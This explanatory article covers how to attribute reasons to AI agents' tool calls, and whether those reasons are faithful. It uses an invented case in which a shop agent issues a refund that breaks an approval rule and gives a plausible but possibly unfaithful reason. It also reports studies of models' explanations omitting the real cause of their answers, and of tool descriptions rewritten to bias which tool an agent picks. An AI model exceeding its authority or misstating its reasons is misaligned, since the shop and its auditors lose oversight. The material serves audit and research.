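# Explaining why an AI agent called a tool: methods, faithfulness and use in compliance review

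## What it means to explain a tool call

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call a tool, read the result and continue. Tools are programs that can, for example, search the web, query a database, make a payment or run a shell command. A tool call is the structured output in which the model names a tool and gives its arguments. Because these calls can move money and alter files, an agent's developers, the company that deploys it and its auditors often need to know why it made a particular call. An explanation layer is software around the agent that attaches a reason to each call. It may take the reason from the model's own words or derive it from records, tests or the model's internal states. A reason can sound plausible but have little to do with what produced the call, and much of the research on the subject concerns this mismatch.

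### The agent loop and a refund

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle by which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, calls tools, and other agents work in much the same way. The software assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tool schemas, each of which gives a tool's name, a plain-language description and the arguments it takes. From this prompt the model produces either a message to the user or a tool call. The model does not run tools itself. When it produces a call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a message instead of another call. One request can lead to hundreds of calls. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far, so the model's input late in a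 run may differ from the conversation a reader sees when scrolling back.

Take an invented case. A web shop runs a customer-service agent with four tools: lookup_order, policy_search, issue_refund and escalate_to_human. A customer writes that her 180-euro headphones arrived cracked. She wants her money back and will otherwise post a bad review. Under the shop's rules a human must approve any refund above 100 euros. The run record, meaning the stored sequence of inputs, tool calls, results and approvals, contains these lines after her message:

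```
{"type": "function_call", "call_id": "c1", "name": "lookup_order",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "4471"}}
{"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "c1",
 "output": {"item": "headphones", "price_eur": 180, "days_since_delivery": 9}}
{"type": "function_call", "call_id": "c2", "name": "policy_search",
 "arguments": {"query": "refund damaged item"}}
{"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "c2",
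 "output": "Damaged goods: full refund within 30 days of delivery.
            Refunds above 100 EUR: a human must approve."}
{"type": "function_call", "call_id": "c3", "name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "4471", "amount_eur": 180}}
{"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "c3", "output": "refund completed"}
```

A reviewer can reconstruct the events from this log. The agent looked up the order, retrieved the rules on approval and damage, and paid out 180 euros with no approval on file. The log does not record why the agent made the payment. Real logs sometimes hold a little more. Codex, for example, can store a reasoning item beside a call, but only a summary is readable and the rest is encrypted.

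### Four questions inside one "why"

Suppose the shop's explanation layer attaches this stated reason to the refund: "The headphones arrived damaged, and the policy grants a full refund within 30 days." Whether this is a good explanation depends on what the reviewer wants to know.

| Question | What would answer it | What the stated reason gives |
|---|---|---|
| Cause: what led the model to choose issue_refund? | The factors that would have changed the call had they been different | Unclear; it may or may not name them |
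| Contrast: why issue_refund and not escalate_to_human? | Something that separates the two options | Nothing; a damaged item is just as good a ground for escalating |
| Support: did the evidence then available back the call? | The results the agent had read before it acted | A partial answer; the order record confirms the date, but only the customer vouches for the damage |
| Permission: did the agent have authority to make the call? | The rule, and an approval | Nothing; the call broke the rule |

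Philosophers have long distinguished some of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. An older edition of the entry describes Galahad, who pursues indefensible ends by pointless means. His false beliefs and odd desires explain what he does, but nothing justifies it. Applying this distinction to AI agents doesn't require claiming that language models have motives. The cause of a call is how it came about, while support and permission depend on whether the evidence favours it and the rules allow it. For example, an agent could call issue_refund merely because that tool came first in its list, but the call would still be justified if a refund was correct and within the limit.

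Contrast needs more care because people rarely state it. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social-science work on explanation, most authors in the area hold that every why-question has the form "why P rather than Q?", though a minority think some why-questions simply ask for the whole causal chain. The philosopher Peter Lipton calls P the fact and Q the foil. *Explainable AI* (2017) gives the example of Mr. Jones, who opened the window because he was hot. That reason doesn't help someone who wondered why he didn't turn on the air conditioner, since being hot would explain either action. Similarly, the cracked headphones explain why the agent paid the refund instead of refusing it, but not why it paid instead of escalating. To explain that, a reason would have to cite something on which the two options differ, for instance that the approval rule played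 no part in the choice.

A contrastive answer can also be much shorter than a complete one. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies agents that programmers build from explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card on its way to get coffee from the office kitchen. The full explanation of why it did this has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of her office. The explanation of why it took its own card instead of a colleague's has only two parts, that it had a card and that it preferred using its own. This works because a program can search the agent's tree of goals. A language model provides no such tree, so anyone who wants the contrastive answer for the refund has to infer it or run tests.

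An explainer may also misjudge the foil, the alternative that the questioner had in mind. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) finds that people and language models differ in their guesses about the foil, and suggests that chatbot users may need to state it. Winikoff gives similar advice. A reviewer of the refund is better off asking "why issue_refund instead of escalate_to_human?" than "why did you refund this?".

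### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, and most of this literature relies on these two terms. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

In the refund example, the stated reason could be true and relevant to the policy without having affected the agent's choice. The agent cited the 30-day limit, and the log confirms that the headphones arrived nine days earlier. But suppose the shop reruns the request many times with a delivery date 60 days back, and the agent refunds every time. The shop then restores the date and deletes the threat of a bad review, and the agent starts to escalate instead. The agent would then have been responding to the threat, not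 the 30-day limit, but a reviewer who checked the stated reason against the log would find nothing wrong with it.

Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome. Their example is a judge who relies on a model's account of why a defendant is likely to reoffend. Reading the account more carefully wouldn't reveal the problem, because anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the account. They also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation short enough to read always leaves something out, so researchers need to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given task and range of inputs.

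In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. The model chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. They took only one answer per version, so this flip could be due to chance, though Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

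### Before the call, within it, and after it

When the model writes its reason matters, because text can only influence what comes later.

The practice of having agents write reasoning text before a tool call goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The researchers prompted PaLM-540B, a Google language model, with a few worked examples in which written thoughts alternate with actions and their results. A thought has no effect on the outside world, but it can shape the next action because it joins the context from which the model generates that action. The format also made agent runs readable, which the researchers presented as a benefit in its own right because people could inspect the thoughts "to understand the decision basis of model actions".

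The evidence for that last claim was thinner than the evidence that the method worked. On ALFWorld, a household text game, ReAct beat methods that learn from demonstrations or rewards by 34 percentage points. Its margin over the same model acting without thoughts was far smaller on a question-answering test (27.4 against 25.7 percent) and a fact-checking test (60.9 against 58.9 percent). The researchers also read a sample of runs and found invented facts or reasoning in 6 percent of ReAct's successes. This checked whether the thoughts were true, but not whether the actions depended on them. Their demonstration that a person can redirect an agent by editing a thought mid-run bears more directly on that question. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed the method's performance to the similarity between the worked examples and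 the task, rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions. This result concerns performance, but it makes it harder to conclude from a successful run with sensible thoughts that the thoughts caused the success.

A model can also give its reason inside the call. Codex's planning tool, for example, has an optional argument named "explanation". If the model writes the tool's name before the arguments, as is common, the explanation comes too late to affect the choice of tool, though it may still affect the arguments that follow it. Even when the model writes the reason first, it may already have chosen the tool internally. Asking for reasons can also change behaviour. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that requesting an explanation changes how accurately models answer.

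Post-hoc explanations, which a model writes after making a choice, are the most open to doubt. When a reviewer asks the refund agent "why did you do that?", the software adds the question to the transcript and the model generates new text, but the computation that selected issue_refund has already finished. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, stresses that the explanation comes from a further pass through the network and that nothing guarantees this pass uses whatever drove the decision. The model could draw on internal states left over from the earlier text, or it could equally construct a plausible reason from the complaint, the policy and the refund, as an outsider would.

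Eftekharizadeh tested this with a cause he controlled. He preceded multiple-choice questions with a sentence in which an unnamed expert endorsed a wrong option. In three small open models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards to explain their choice, three of the four models he tested attributed it to the expert in 1.8 percent of cases or fewer, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent. The explanations were capped at 48 tokens (roughly, word fragments), and the task was answering questions, not calling tools. Still, there is a large gap between how much the sentence affected the answers and how often the explanations mentioned it. The test cannot show whether the models ignored the expert's sentence when generating their explanations or used it without mentioning it, because both would leave the same transcript.

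There is evidence on the other side. Mayne and colleagues asked whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on a similar input. If A is the observer's accuracy, their measure is

(A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. An observer who goes from 70 to 80 percent scores one third. Across 18 models, on 7,000 pairs of inputs about health, business and ethics, the scores ran from 11 to 37 percent. Models' own explanations also beat those written by other models that had given the same answer, including stronger ones, which suggests some access to their own workings. Yet 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction.

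Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to introspection. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) counters that, in the experiments it examines, a simple classifier given only the input representations matches the models' performance. It also describes a study of models fine-tuned to choose among products. The models' reports of how heavily they weighed each feature correlated at about 0.5 with the actual weights behind their choices. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall results mixed. The agent's own explanation of the refund is therefore worth testing, but it is not strong enough evidence to close the file.

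### What different studies can show

Nobody can observe the decision process directly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions.

The most direct method is to change an input and run the agent again. For example, a reviewer can lower the price of the headphones to 90 euros, or remove the threat, and see whether the call changes. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) favours such tests because the model's own behaviour shows whether the claim is true. However, the result holds only for the edit tested, and if an edit changes several things at once, the test can't show which one mattered. Language models also vary from run to run and react to small changes such as a missing comma, so Herrewijnen and colleagues warn against reading much into single runs. With enough repetitions, input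 changes can help answer questions about cause and contrast.

Internal measurements look for the factor inside the network, but a model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. In one of Eftekharizadeh's models, a direction in the activations that encoded the expert's choice appeared to influence the explanation, but a direction he fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. Failing to find an influence is also weak evidence that there is none, because the test covers only one route at one place in the network.

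Recorded runs are well suited to questions about support and permission. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho et al., 2026) compared checks on agents' logs with attribution, which assigns each factor a number for its contribution to an outcome. Attribution identified factors that tend to accompany failure across many runs, while the log checks identified which constraint a particular run had violated. In the refund case, a reviewer needs only the amount, the rule and the missing approval. But no number of logs will show whether the threat of a bad review influenced the call.

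Experiments with reviewers measure how explanations affect the people who read them, but explanations can improve people's decisions without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to spot the model's errors, even though every explanation would be false.

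## How explanation layers obtain a reason for each call

A developer can get a reason for each tool call by adding a text argument for it to the tool's schema. The model then writes the reason when it fills in the other arguments, such as an order number and an amount. Other explanation layers take the reason from text the model writes before the call, have a second model write it from the run record, or show a fixed label. Researchers can also look for a reason by removing tools and rerunning the agent, or by training a probe on the model's activations, but these methods are more experiments than sources of text for a log.

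### A reason field in the tool schema

Spring AI, a Java framework for building applications on language models, provides the added field through its Tool Argument Augmenter. *Explainable AI Agents* (Tzolov, 2025) describes the steps. The developer defines the extra fields once, and the framework adds them to each tool's schema before sending it to the model. The model returns values for these fields along with the tool's original arguments. The framework then passes the extra values to the developer's code, which can log or store them, and runs the tool with only the original arguments. Developers can therefore use the feature with tools they can't modify, including tools on remote servers.

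Tzolov's example has three extra fields: innerThought for the model's reasoning, confidence for a rating of low, medium or high, and memoryNotes for points to keep for later conversations. With the first two, the refund call would look like this:

```
{"type": "function_call", "call_id": "c3", "name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {
   "order_id": "4471",
   "amount_eur": 180,
   "innerThought": "The headphones arrived damaged, and the policy
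                    grants a full refund within 30 days.",
   "confidence": "high"}}
```

The refund program itself receives only this:

```
{"order_id": "4471", "amount_eur": 180}
```

Spring's reference manual, *Tool Calling*, also documents a setting that leaves the extra fields in place for tools that can ignore them. Either way, the developer has to make sure the reason is saved, because the code that receives the extra fields is optional. Tzolov (2026), in *Tool Calling in Spring AI 2.0*, explains that the framework's conversation memory by default stores the user's message and the final answer but no tool calls. A shop that relied on this memory alone would have no record of the reason for the refund.

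ToolRegistry, a Python library for managing tools, has a similar field named toolcall_reason. Unlike innerThought in Tzolov's example, it is optional. For the refund tool, the difference in the schema is a single entry:

```
Spring AI example:  "required": ["order_id", "amount_eur", "innerThought"]
ToolRegistry:       "required": ["order_id", "amount_eur"]
```

Under the second schema, the model can make either of these calls:

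```
{"order_id": "4471", "amount_eur": 180,
 "toolcall_reason": "The item arrived damaged; I expect a full refund."}

{"order_id": "4471", "amount_eur": 180}
```

According to ToolRegistry's *Rationale-Augmented Tool Calling*, the field is off by default in the core library and on by default in the companion package that serves ready-made tools. Developers can also switch it on for individual tools. The shop could ask for a reason on issue_refund and skip it on lookup_order. This would save tokens, because the field lengthens the schema sent with every request and the model has to write the reason before the software can run the tool.

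If the reason field is optional, the log may have gaps, possibly on the very call a reviewer asks about. Making the field required fills those gaps, but with text of uncertain value. Spring's manual warns developers that when an argument is required and the model cannot determine its value, the model "will make one up". The warning is about ordinary arguments such as email addresses, but it also applies to reasons, because the model will write a sentence in a required field even if nothing available to it at the time identifies what led to the call. The provider's settings can also prevent developers from simply leaving the field optional. OpenAI recommends strict mode, which guarantees that calls match the schema. In that mode, OpenAI's *Function calling* requires developers to mark every field as required, so a developer who wants an optional reason has to allow the value null.

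A tutorial on the programming site Baeldung shows what such fields contain. Its test agent answers questions about patients, and one of its tools looks up a patient's health status by patient ID. When the tester asked about a patient by name, the agent called this tool straight away, and its stated reason was that the tool retrieves a patient's status based on their name. The call failed, so the agent fetched the ID with another tool and tried again successfully. The log is useful to a developer because the mistaken description may well have caused the failed call. If it did, the stated reason was a faithful account of the agent's choice even though it was wrong about the tool. The confidence field was less informative, since all five calls in the tutorial's logs were rated "high", including the one that failed.

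### Think-Augmented Function Calling

ToolRegistry's field follows a method that Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Augmented Function Calling*, proposed for making arguments more accurate. Their starting point is a function f, here a tool, with a set of arguments 𝒫 = {p₁, …, pₙ}. They define a version f′ that takes one more argument, named think, in which the model writes its reasoning:

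f′(𝒫, think) = f(𝒫)

This says that the extra text doesn't change what the tool does with a given set of arguments, because the software removes it before running the tool. Any benefit has to come from the model choosing different arguments, which the second equation describes:

P(𝒫, think | x, C) = P(think | x, C) · P(𝒫 | x, C, think)

P(· | ·) is the probability that the model writes one thing given another, x is the user's input, and C is the context (the function descriptions and the conversation so far). The model first writes the think text given x and C, then writes the arguments given x, C and the think text.

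The equation can't establish Wei and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning precedes and informs the arguments, because it is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any two quantities in either order. The same joint probability also equals P(𝒫 | x, C) · P(think | x, C, 𝒫), which describes a model that fills in the arguments and then writes a reason for them. Even when the think text comes first, the arguments may not depend on it. If the model would write 180 euros regardless of its think text, then P(𝒫 | x, C, think) equals P(𝒫 | x, C), and the original equation is still true.

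The method can also ask for a separate reason for each difficult argument. Wei and colleagues score an argument's complexity as

ψ(pᵢ) = σ(α₁ · dep(pᵢ) + α₂ · type(pᵢ) + α₃ · constraint(pᵢ)),

where dep measures how much the argument depends on others, type how complicated its data type is, and constraint how strict its validation rules are. The α values are weights, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Arguments that score above 0.6 get their own reasoning. In the refund call, amount_eur would be a likelier candidate than order_id, because it depends on the order and has an approval limit attached.

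The researchers tested the method on ToolBench, a benchmark built on more than 16,000 real web services. The pass rate is the share of tasks an agent completed within ten tool calls. For the win rate, a language model compared pairs of solutions and picked the better one. These are the averages, in percent:

| Model | Pass rate, standard | Pass rate, with think | Win rate, standard | Win rate, with think |
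|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3 | 29.7 | 33.4 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7 | 31.2 | 34.9 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.5 | 42.7 | 48.3 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.2 | 46.4 | 52.0 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.9 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 59.2 | 69.4 | 71.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.4 | 60.3 | 70.5 | 72.2 |

Pass rates rose by a small but consistent 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points. Both versions of each agent ran in the ReAct format, so this gain is over standard agents that already wrote thoughts before acting. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the field alone, since the researchers also refined the field's description over five rounds using validation results. In a separate comparison of the arguments, GPT-4o as judge rated the think version better in 69.6 percent of cases and the standard version better in 18.2 percent. Most of the think version's losses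 were on simple functions with one argument, where the extra reasoning added needless complication.

None of these numbers measure faithfulness. The pass rate could rise because the model does more computation before choosing the arguments, or because the refined description contains useful guidance. In either case, the think text might not name the factors that decided the arguments. Testing this would have required swapping in a different reason and checking whether the arguments changed. One part of the method aims at plausibility, because it adjusts tool descriptions until the model's reasoning resembles reasoning written by human annotators. A refund agent tuned this way would cite damage and deadlines, as a human clerk would, whether or not a threatened bad review had influenced it.

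### The order in which a model writes a call

Wei and colleagues' equations start with a function that has already been chosen, but a reviewer who wants to know why the agent issued a refund instead of escalating needs an explanation of that choice.

The same notation can include that choice. Let n be the tool's name. If the model writes the name, then the reason, then the arguments, the probability of the whole call is

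P(n | x, C) · P(think | x, C, n) · P(𝒫 | x, C, n, think).

The think text doesn't appear in the first factor, so in the refund call it can affect only the amount and the order number.

Current formats fit this order. In OpenAI's format, a call consists of a name and a separate string that holds the arguments. OpenAI's *Streaming events*, which documents how output reaches an application piece by piece, has a dedicated event for fragments of the arguments. A streamed call opens with the tool's name and an empty argument string, and the fragments follow, so the application receives the name before any of the reason. This is strong evidence that the model generates the name first, but not quite proof, because a provider could in principle hold back the output and rearrange it. *ToolRegistry* (Ding and Stevens, 2026) describes tool calls across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini as a function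 name with JSON arguments, although the details differ. The same order is therefore likely for Anthropic and Gemini, but the layout of a finished call doesn't show which part the model wrote first.

The order of the fields inside the arguments matters too. Ding and Stevens write that their library has the model state why it is calling a tool before it fills in the remaining parameters. Yet in the example in ToolRegistry's documentation, the call gives the city first and the reason second:

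```
"arguments": {
  "city": "Tokyo",
  "toolcall_reason": "The user asked about weather in Tokyo, ..."}
```

If the model writes the fields in this order, the reason can't have influenced either the tool or the city. Tzolov's weather example has the same layout, with the location before innerThought, and so does the refund call shown earlier. A developer can put the reason field first in the schema so the reason can influence the arguments, then check the raw calls to see whether the model keeps that order.

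Tzolov says the field is meant to make the model state its reasoning before the software runs a tool. That is accurate, because the software runs the tool only after the model has finished the call, but the model chooses the tool in a separate, earlier step. The gap between the two steps can still be useful. For example, the software could hold every refund above 100 euros and show the reason to a member of staff before any money moves. Spring's manual lists this kind of approval gate among the uses for a customised tool loop.

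A reason can also affect later calls if the software keeps it in the conversation. If the model wrote in the reason field for policy_search that it needed to check whether the refund required approval, that sentence would be in the context when the model later chose between issue_refund and escalate_to_human. Tzolov presents this as a benefit, since stored reasoning can inform later conversations. But a mistaken reason would persist too. If the agent stored a note that the damage was confirmed when the customer had only claimed it, a later run could treat the claim as fact.

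### Text written before the call

When the model writes reasoning text r before it starts the call, the name comes after the reasoning:

P(r | x, C) · P(n | x, C, r) · P(𝒫 | x, C, r, n).

Now the reasoning could have determined the choice of tool, unless the model had already settled on issue_refund internally.

Developers can get visible text of this kind by asking for it in the prompt, as a second Baeldung tutorial does with Embabel, another Java framework for agents. The tutorial's system prompt instructs the model to write a block of text for each tool it plans to call, covering why it needs the tool, what it expects to learn, what advantage the tool has over the alternatives and how confident it is in the choice. The tutorial calls a schema field a "hard contract" and a prompt instruction a "soft convention". The prompt works with any model and needs no changes to the tools, but the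 model may not comply, and software has to extract the reasons from semi-structured text.

The tutorial's template puts the tool's name on the first line of each block and the reason for choosing it on the second, so the text before the call has the same problem as the schema fields. Moving the name to the last line would help. The prompt also tells the model to call at least two tools. In the run the tutorial prints, the agent looked for street parking and metered parking, and explained both calls by cost and availability without mentioning this instruction. This is a single run, and the agent might have made both calls anyway, but a reviewer who read only the reasons wouldn't know that the prompt required a second call.

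Some models produce such text without an elaborate template. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, the company trained GPT-5 to describe its plans and progress in messages called tool preambles, and developers can ask for anything from one short plan to a detailed explanation of every call. kun432, in *GPT-5の Preamble を試す*, quotes OpenAI's documentation as placing the preamble after the model's hidden chain of thought and before the call. The preamble can therefore come before the tool's name but after the reasoning in which the model chose the tool. In *Realtime API Preamble Inconsistent*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone building a voice agent estimates that it skips the preamble about a third of the time when it calls the same tool repeatedly.

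OpenAI lets reviewers read only a summary of the hidden chain of thought. According to the documentation for TanStack, a third-party software kit, applications can get these summaries through OpenAI's newer Responses interface but not through the older Chat Completions interface, where the model still uses reasoning tokens but outsiders cannot see them. In another forum thread, *How differentiate preamble from final response during streaming?*, a developer reports that the summary before a tool call is often empty. Forum posts are weak evidence of how often this happens, but an explanation layer built on summaries needs to handle empty ones.

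A reviewer who reads a summary also has less information than the agent had. According to OpenAI's documentation, developers should send a reasoning model's reasoning items back to it along with the tool results. When the model later chooses issue_refund, its input can therefore include the hidden reasoning from the lookup_order call, while the reviewer sees at most a summary of that reasoning.

A reviewer also cannot assume that a model always reasons before it calls a tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, a guide to an earlier model family, lists "none" among the settings for how much the model reasons. The model page for the company's newest flagship, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists settings from low to max but no way to turn reasoning off. However, the developer guide, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, introduces asynchronous tool calling, which lets the model keep reasoning or call other tools after it has issued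 a call. Reasoning stored next to a refund may therefore date from after the refund, so the run record has to preserve the exact order of events.

### A second model as narrator

An explanation layer can also give the run record to a different language model, which writes a reason for each call without involving the agent. This works with any agent that keeps a run record, including agents whose schemas and prompts the reviewer can't change. It requires at least one more model request, but the agent doesn't have to wait for it, and the shop could have the second model explain only refunds above 100 euros.

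The narrator reads only the log and has no access to the agent's internal states. From the shop's log, it could correctly report that the agent retrieved the approval rule and then paid without an approval, which the agent's own reason omitted. If it added that the agent overlooked the rule, it would be guessing, because the log is equally consistent with an agent that read the rule and gave in to the customer's threat. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations predict their behaviour better than explanations from other models do. This suggests that a narrator loses some information, although they studied answers to questions, not tool calls. A narrator that can read the agent's stated reason may also just rephrase it, and a reviewer could then mistake one account for two. Withholding the stated reason from the narrator would avoid this.

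### Labels in place of reasons

ConnectOnion, which makes a framework for building agents, at first used a reason field but later dropped it. Its *An Action Is Not a Reason* describes how the developers asked an agent whether a machine was ready for release. The agent ran a command that prints the operating system version, and the interface showed a "reason" field above the call. The model filled it with a long sentence saying that it needed to inspect the operating system because the user had asked it to verify release readiness. The developers objected that this repeated the request, took up too much of a phone screen and presented "a generated account of motivation as though it were an observable fact".

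Version 1.7 renamed the field to "summary" and described it to the model as a short action phrase. In a replay of the same check, the interface showed "Check the operating system" and how long the call took, with the command and its output one click away. Older recordings and outside clients that lack a summary get a fixed label derived from the tool's name.

The evidence is one replayed run, but the change makes the interface less misleading about what it displays. A reader can check "Refund order 4471" against the call beneath it, whereas nothing in the log would confirm a claim about motive. The model still writes the summary, though, and could put "Check refund eligibility" above a call that issues the refund. A fixed label such as "Issue refund" avoids this mismatch because the software produces it from the name of the tool that ran.

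ConnectOnion's developers would leave explanations of why the agent called a tool to the conversation, where a user can examine them. The timing is worse for a compliance reviewer, because an answer given in conversation is a post-hoc explanation, whereas a reason field at least holds text from before the tool ran.

### Comparing the sources

| Source of the reason | Timing | Extra cost | Access needed | What its writer could see |
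|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field inside the call | After the tool's name, before the tool runs | Longer schemas and longer calls | The tool schemas | The agent's context, including the name just written |
| Prompted text or preamble | Usually before the tool's name | Longer output; some software to extract it | The prompt | The agent's context and any hidden reasoning |
| Reasoning text | Before the tool's name, if the model reasons first | Reasoning tokens | A model whose reasoning is readable | The agent's context |
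| Provider's summary | After the reasoning it summarises | Little beyond the reasoning itself | An interface that offers summaries | Presumably the hidden reasoning |
| Second model | After the call, often after the run | At least one more model request | The run record | Whatever the record contains |
| Fixed label | Set in advance for each tool | Almost none | The tool's name | Nothing about the particular run |

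Even a writer with the agent's full context may lack the fact that explains the call, because the surrounding software can limit which tools the agent can use. OpenAI lets developers force the model to call a particular function, or restrict it to a subset of its tools without changing the list of tools they send. Suppose a configuration error at the shop had removed escalate_to_human from the permitted subset. The tool would still appear in the list, so both the agent and a narrator could give a sensible reason for preferring a refund, even though the agent couldn't have escalated. Spring's tool search, meant for agents with dozens of tools or more, can have a similar effect because it shows the model only the tools that the model has already searched for and found. To explain why the agent didn't escalate, the shop would need to have stored each request's settings and the list of tools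 the model could call at that moment.

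## Experiments that change the tools or the inputs

Even a complete record of the refund run would not show what led the agent to issue the refund. To find out, the shop has to change something and rerun the agent. It can remove a tool, rewrite a tool's description, delete a sentence from the customer's message or withhold a record, and then count how often the agent still issues the refund. These experiments need only the agent's inputs and outputs, so they also work on models the shop reaches through a provider's interface. Many of them record what the agent did but don't examine the reason it gave. The best-known experiments that do examine reasons used multiple-choice questions, not tool calls.

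### Removing tools

The simplest change is to take a tool away. In an invented example, the shop wants to know how much lookup_order and policy_search help the agent answer customers who ask whether they can still return an item. It grades the answers from 0 to 1:

| Tools available | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| lookup_order | 0.6 |
| policy_search | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The benefit of lookup_order depends on what else the agent has. It adds 0.4 when there is no other tool and 0.6 when the agent can also search the policy, since a delivery date is more useful to an agent that knows the deadline. The Shapley value, from a 1953 paper by L. S. Shapley on cooperative games, averages a tool's contribution over every order in which one could add the tools. Two tools have two possible orders, so

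φ(lookup_order) = ½(0.6 − 0.2) + ½(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5

φ(policy_search) = ½(0.3 − 0.2) + ½(0.9 − 0.6) = 0.2

The values sum to 0.7, the gain from having both tools instead of neither. Removing the tools one at a time from the full set would credit lookup_order with 0.6 and policy_search with 0.3. These credits sum to 0.9 because both include the extra benefit of having the two tools together.

For a set T of n tools, the value of tool i is

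φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S of the other tools and v(S) is the score with only the tools in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the tools in S come before tool i. A tool that never changes the score gets zero, and two tools that always contribute equally get equal values.

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) applies this formula to agents. The method runs the agent with all its tools to get a baseline response, then without each tool in turn, and then with randomly chosen subsets of the tools. The score v(S) is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the new response and the baseline, which measures how close the two texts are in meaning. An exact calculation would need 2ⁿ runs for n tools, or 256 for eight. Sampling a fraction ρ of the remaining subsets reduces this to roughly n + ρ(2ⁿ − n − 1),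 or about 130 runs for eight tools when ρ is 0.5. With sampling, the values may no longer sum exactly to the total gain.

Horovicz tested the method on GPT-4o-mini with working tools from a benchmark called API-Bank. With three tools and nine prompts, the expected tool, such as a calculator for arithmetic, always scored highest. The scores were stable across three repetitions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.945. When the agent also had four irrelevant tools, including a music player and an alarm, the expected tool averaged 0.53 and the irrelevant ones 0.07. The expected tool scored highest for six of seven prompts.

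Another test removed the highest-scoring tool, which lowered the response's similarity to the baseline by 0.67 on average. Removing the lowest-scoring tool lowered it by 0.05. Horovicz calls this a test of faithfulness, but the method computes the scores from the effect of removing each tool, so a large difference is close to guaranteed. The test also doesn't measure faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because a tool's score doesn't describe how the model reached its decision.

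The scores can also be hard to interpret. For the prompt "Calculate (5+6)*3", the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98, although GPT-4o-mini can presumably do this arithmetic without it. Some of the score may reflect a change in how the agent phrased its answer.

More importantly for a reviewer, a tool's contribution to the response doesn't show why the agent called it. In the refund run, issue_refund would probably score highly, because without it the agent would have had to tell the customer something else. It would score just as highly whether the agent paid because of the damage or because of the threat. If the agent read the approval rule and paid anyway, its final message might have been the same without policy_search, which would then score near zero even if the agent had a good reason to call it. Since the method compares only the text of responses, an agent that falsely claimed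 to have made a refund would look much like one that had made it.

The shop could get closer to answering its question by defining v(S) as the share of runs in which the agent calls issue_refund. A large negative value for escalate_to_human would then mean that its presence makes refunds less likely, and a value near zero would mean that it hardly affects the decision to refund. This would help with the contrastive question, but it would divide the credit only among the tools and leave out the customer's message. Horovicz also notes that the method doesn't separately report how tools work in combination or account for the order in which the agent calls them.

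### Rewriting tool descriptions

A model reads the tools' descriptions with every request, so their wording can affect its choice even when the tools do the same thing. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested this by giving models two copies of one tool. The copies differed only in a number at the end of the name and in the description. The requests came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of whether models call functions correctly, and each request ran with both orders of the copies. These are the percentages of requests in which the model called the edited copy and the original copy correctly:

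| Change to the description | GPT-4.1: edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited / original |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool the most effective and says to use it whenever possible | 78.3 / 10.5 | 66.9 / 8.5 |
| Says the tool is actively maintained | 79.7 / 18.6 | 47.7 / 27.1 |
| Adds a usage example | 47.3 / 41.9 | 46.7 / 29.3 |
| Claims over 100,000 users | 57.9 / 45.0 | 38.2 / 37.8 |
| Combines several edits | 75.6 / 6.2 | 69.6 / 6.2 |

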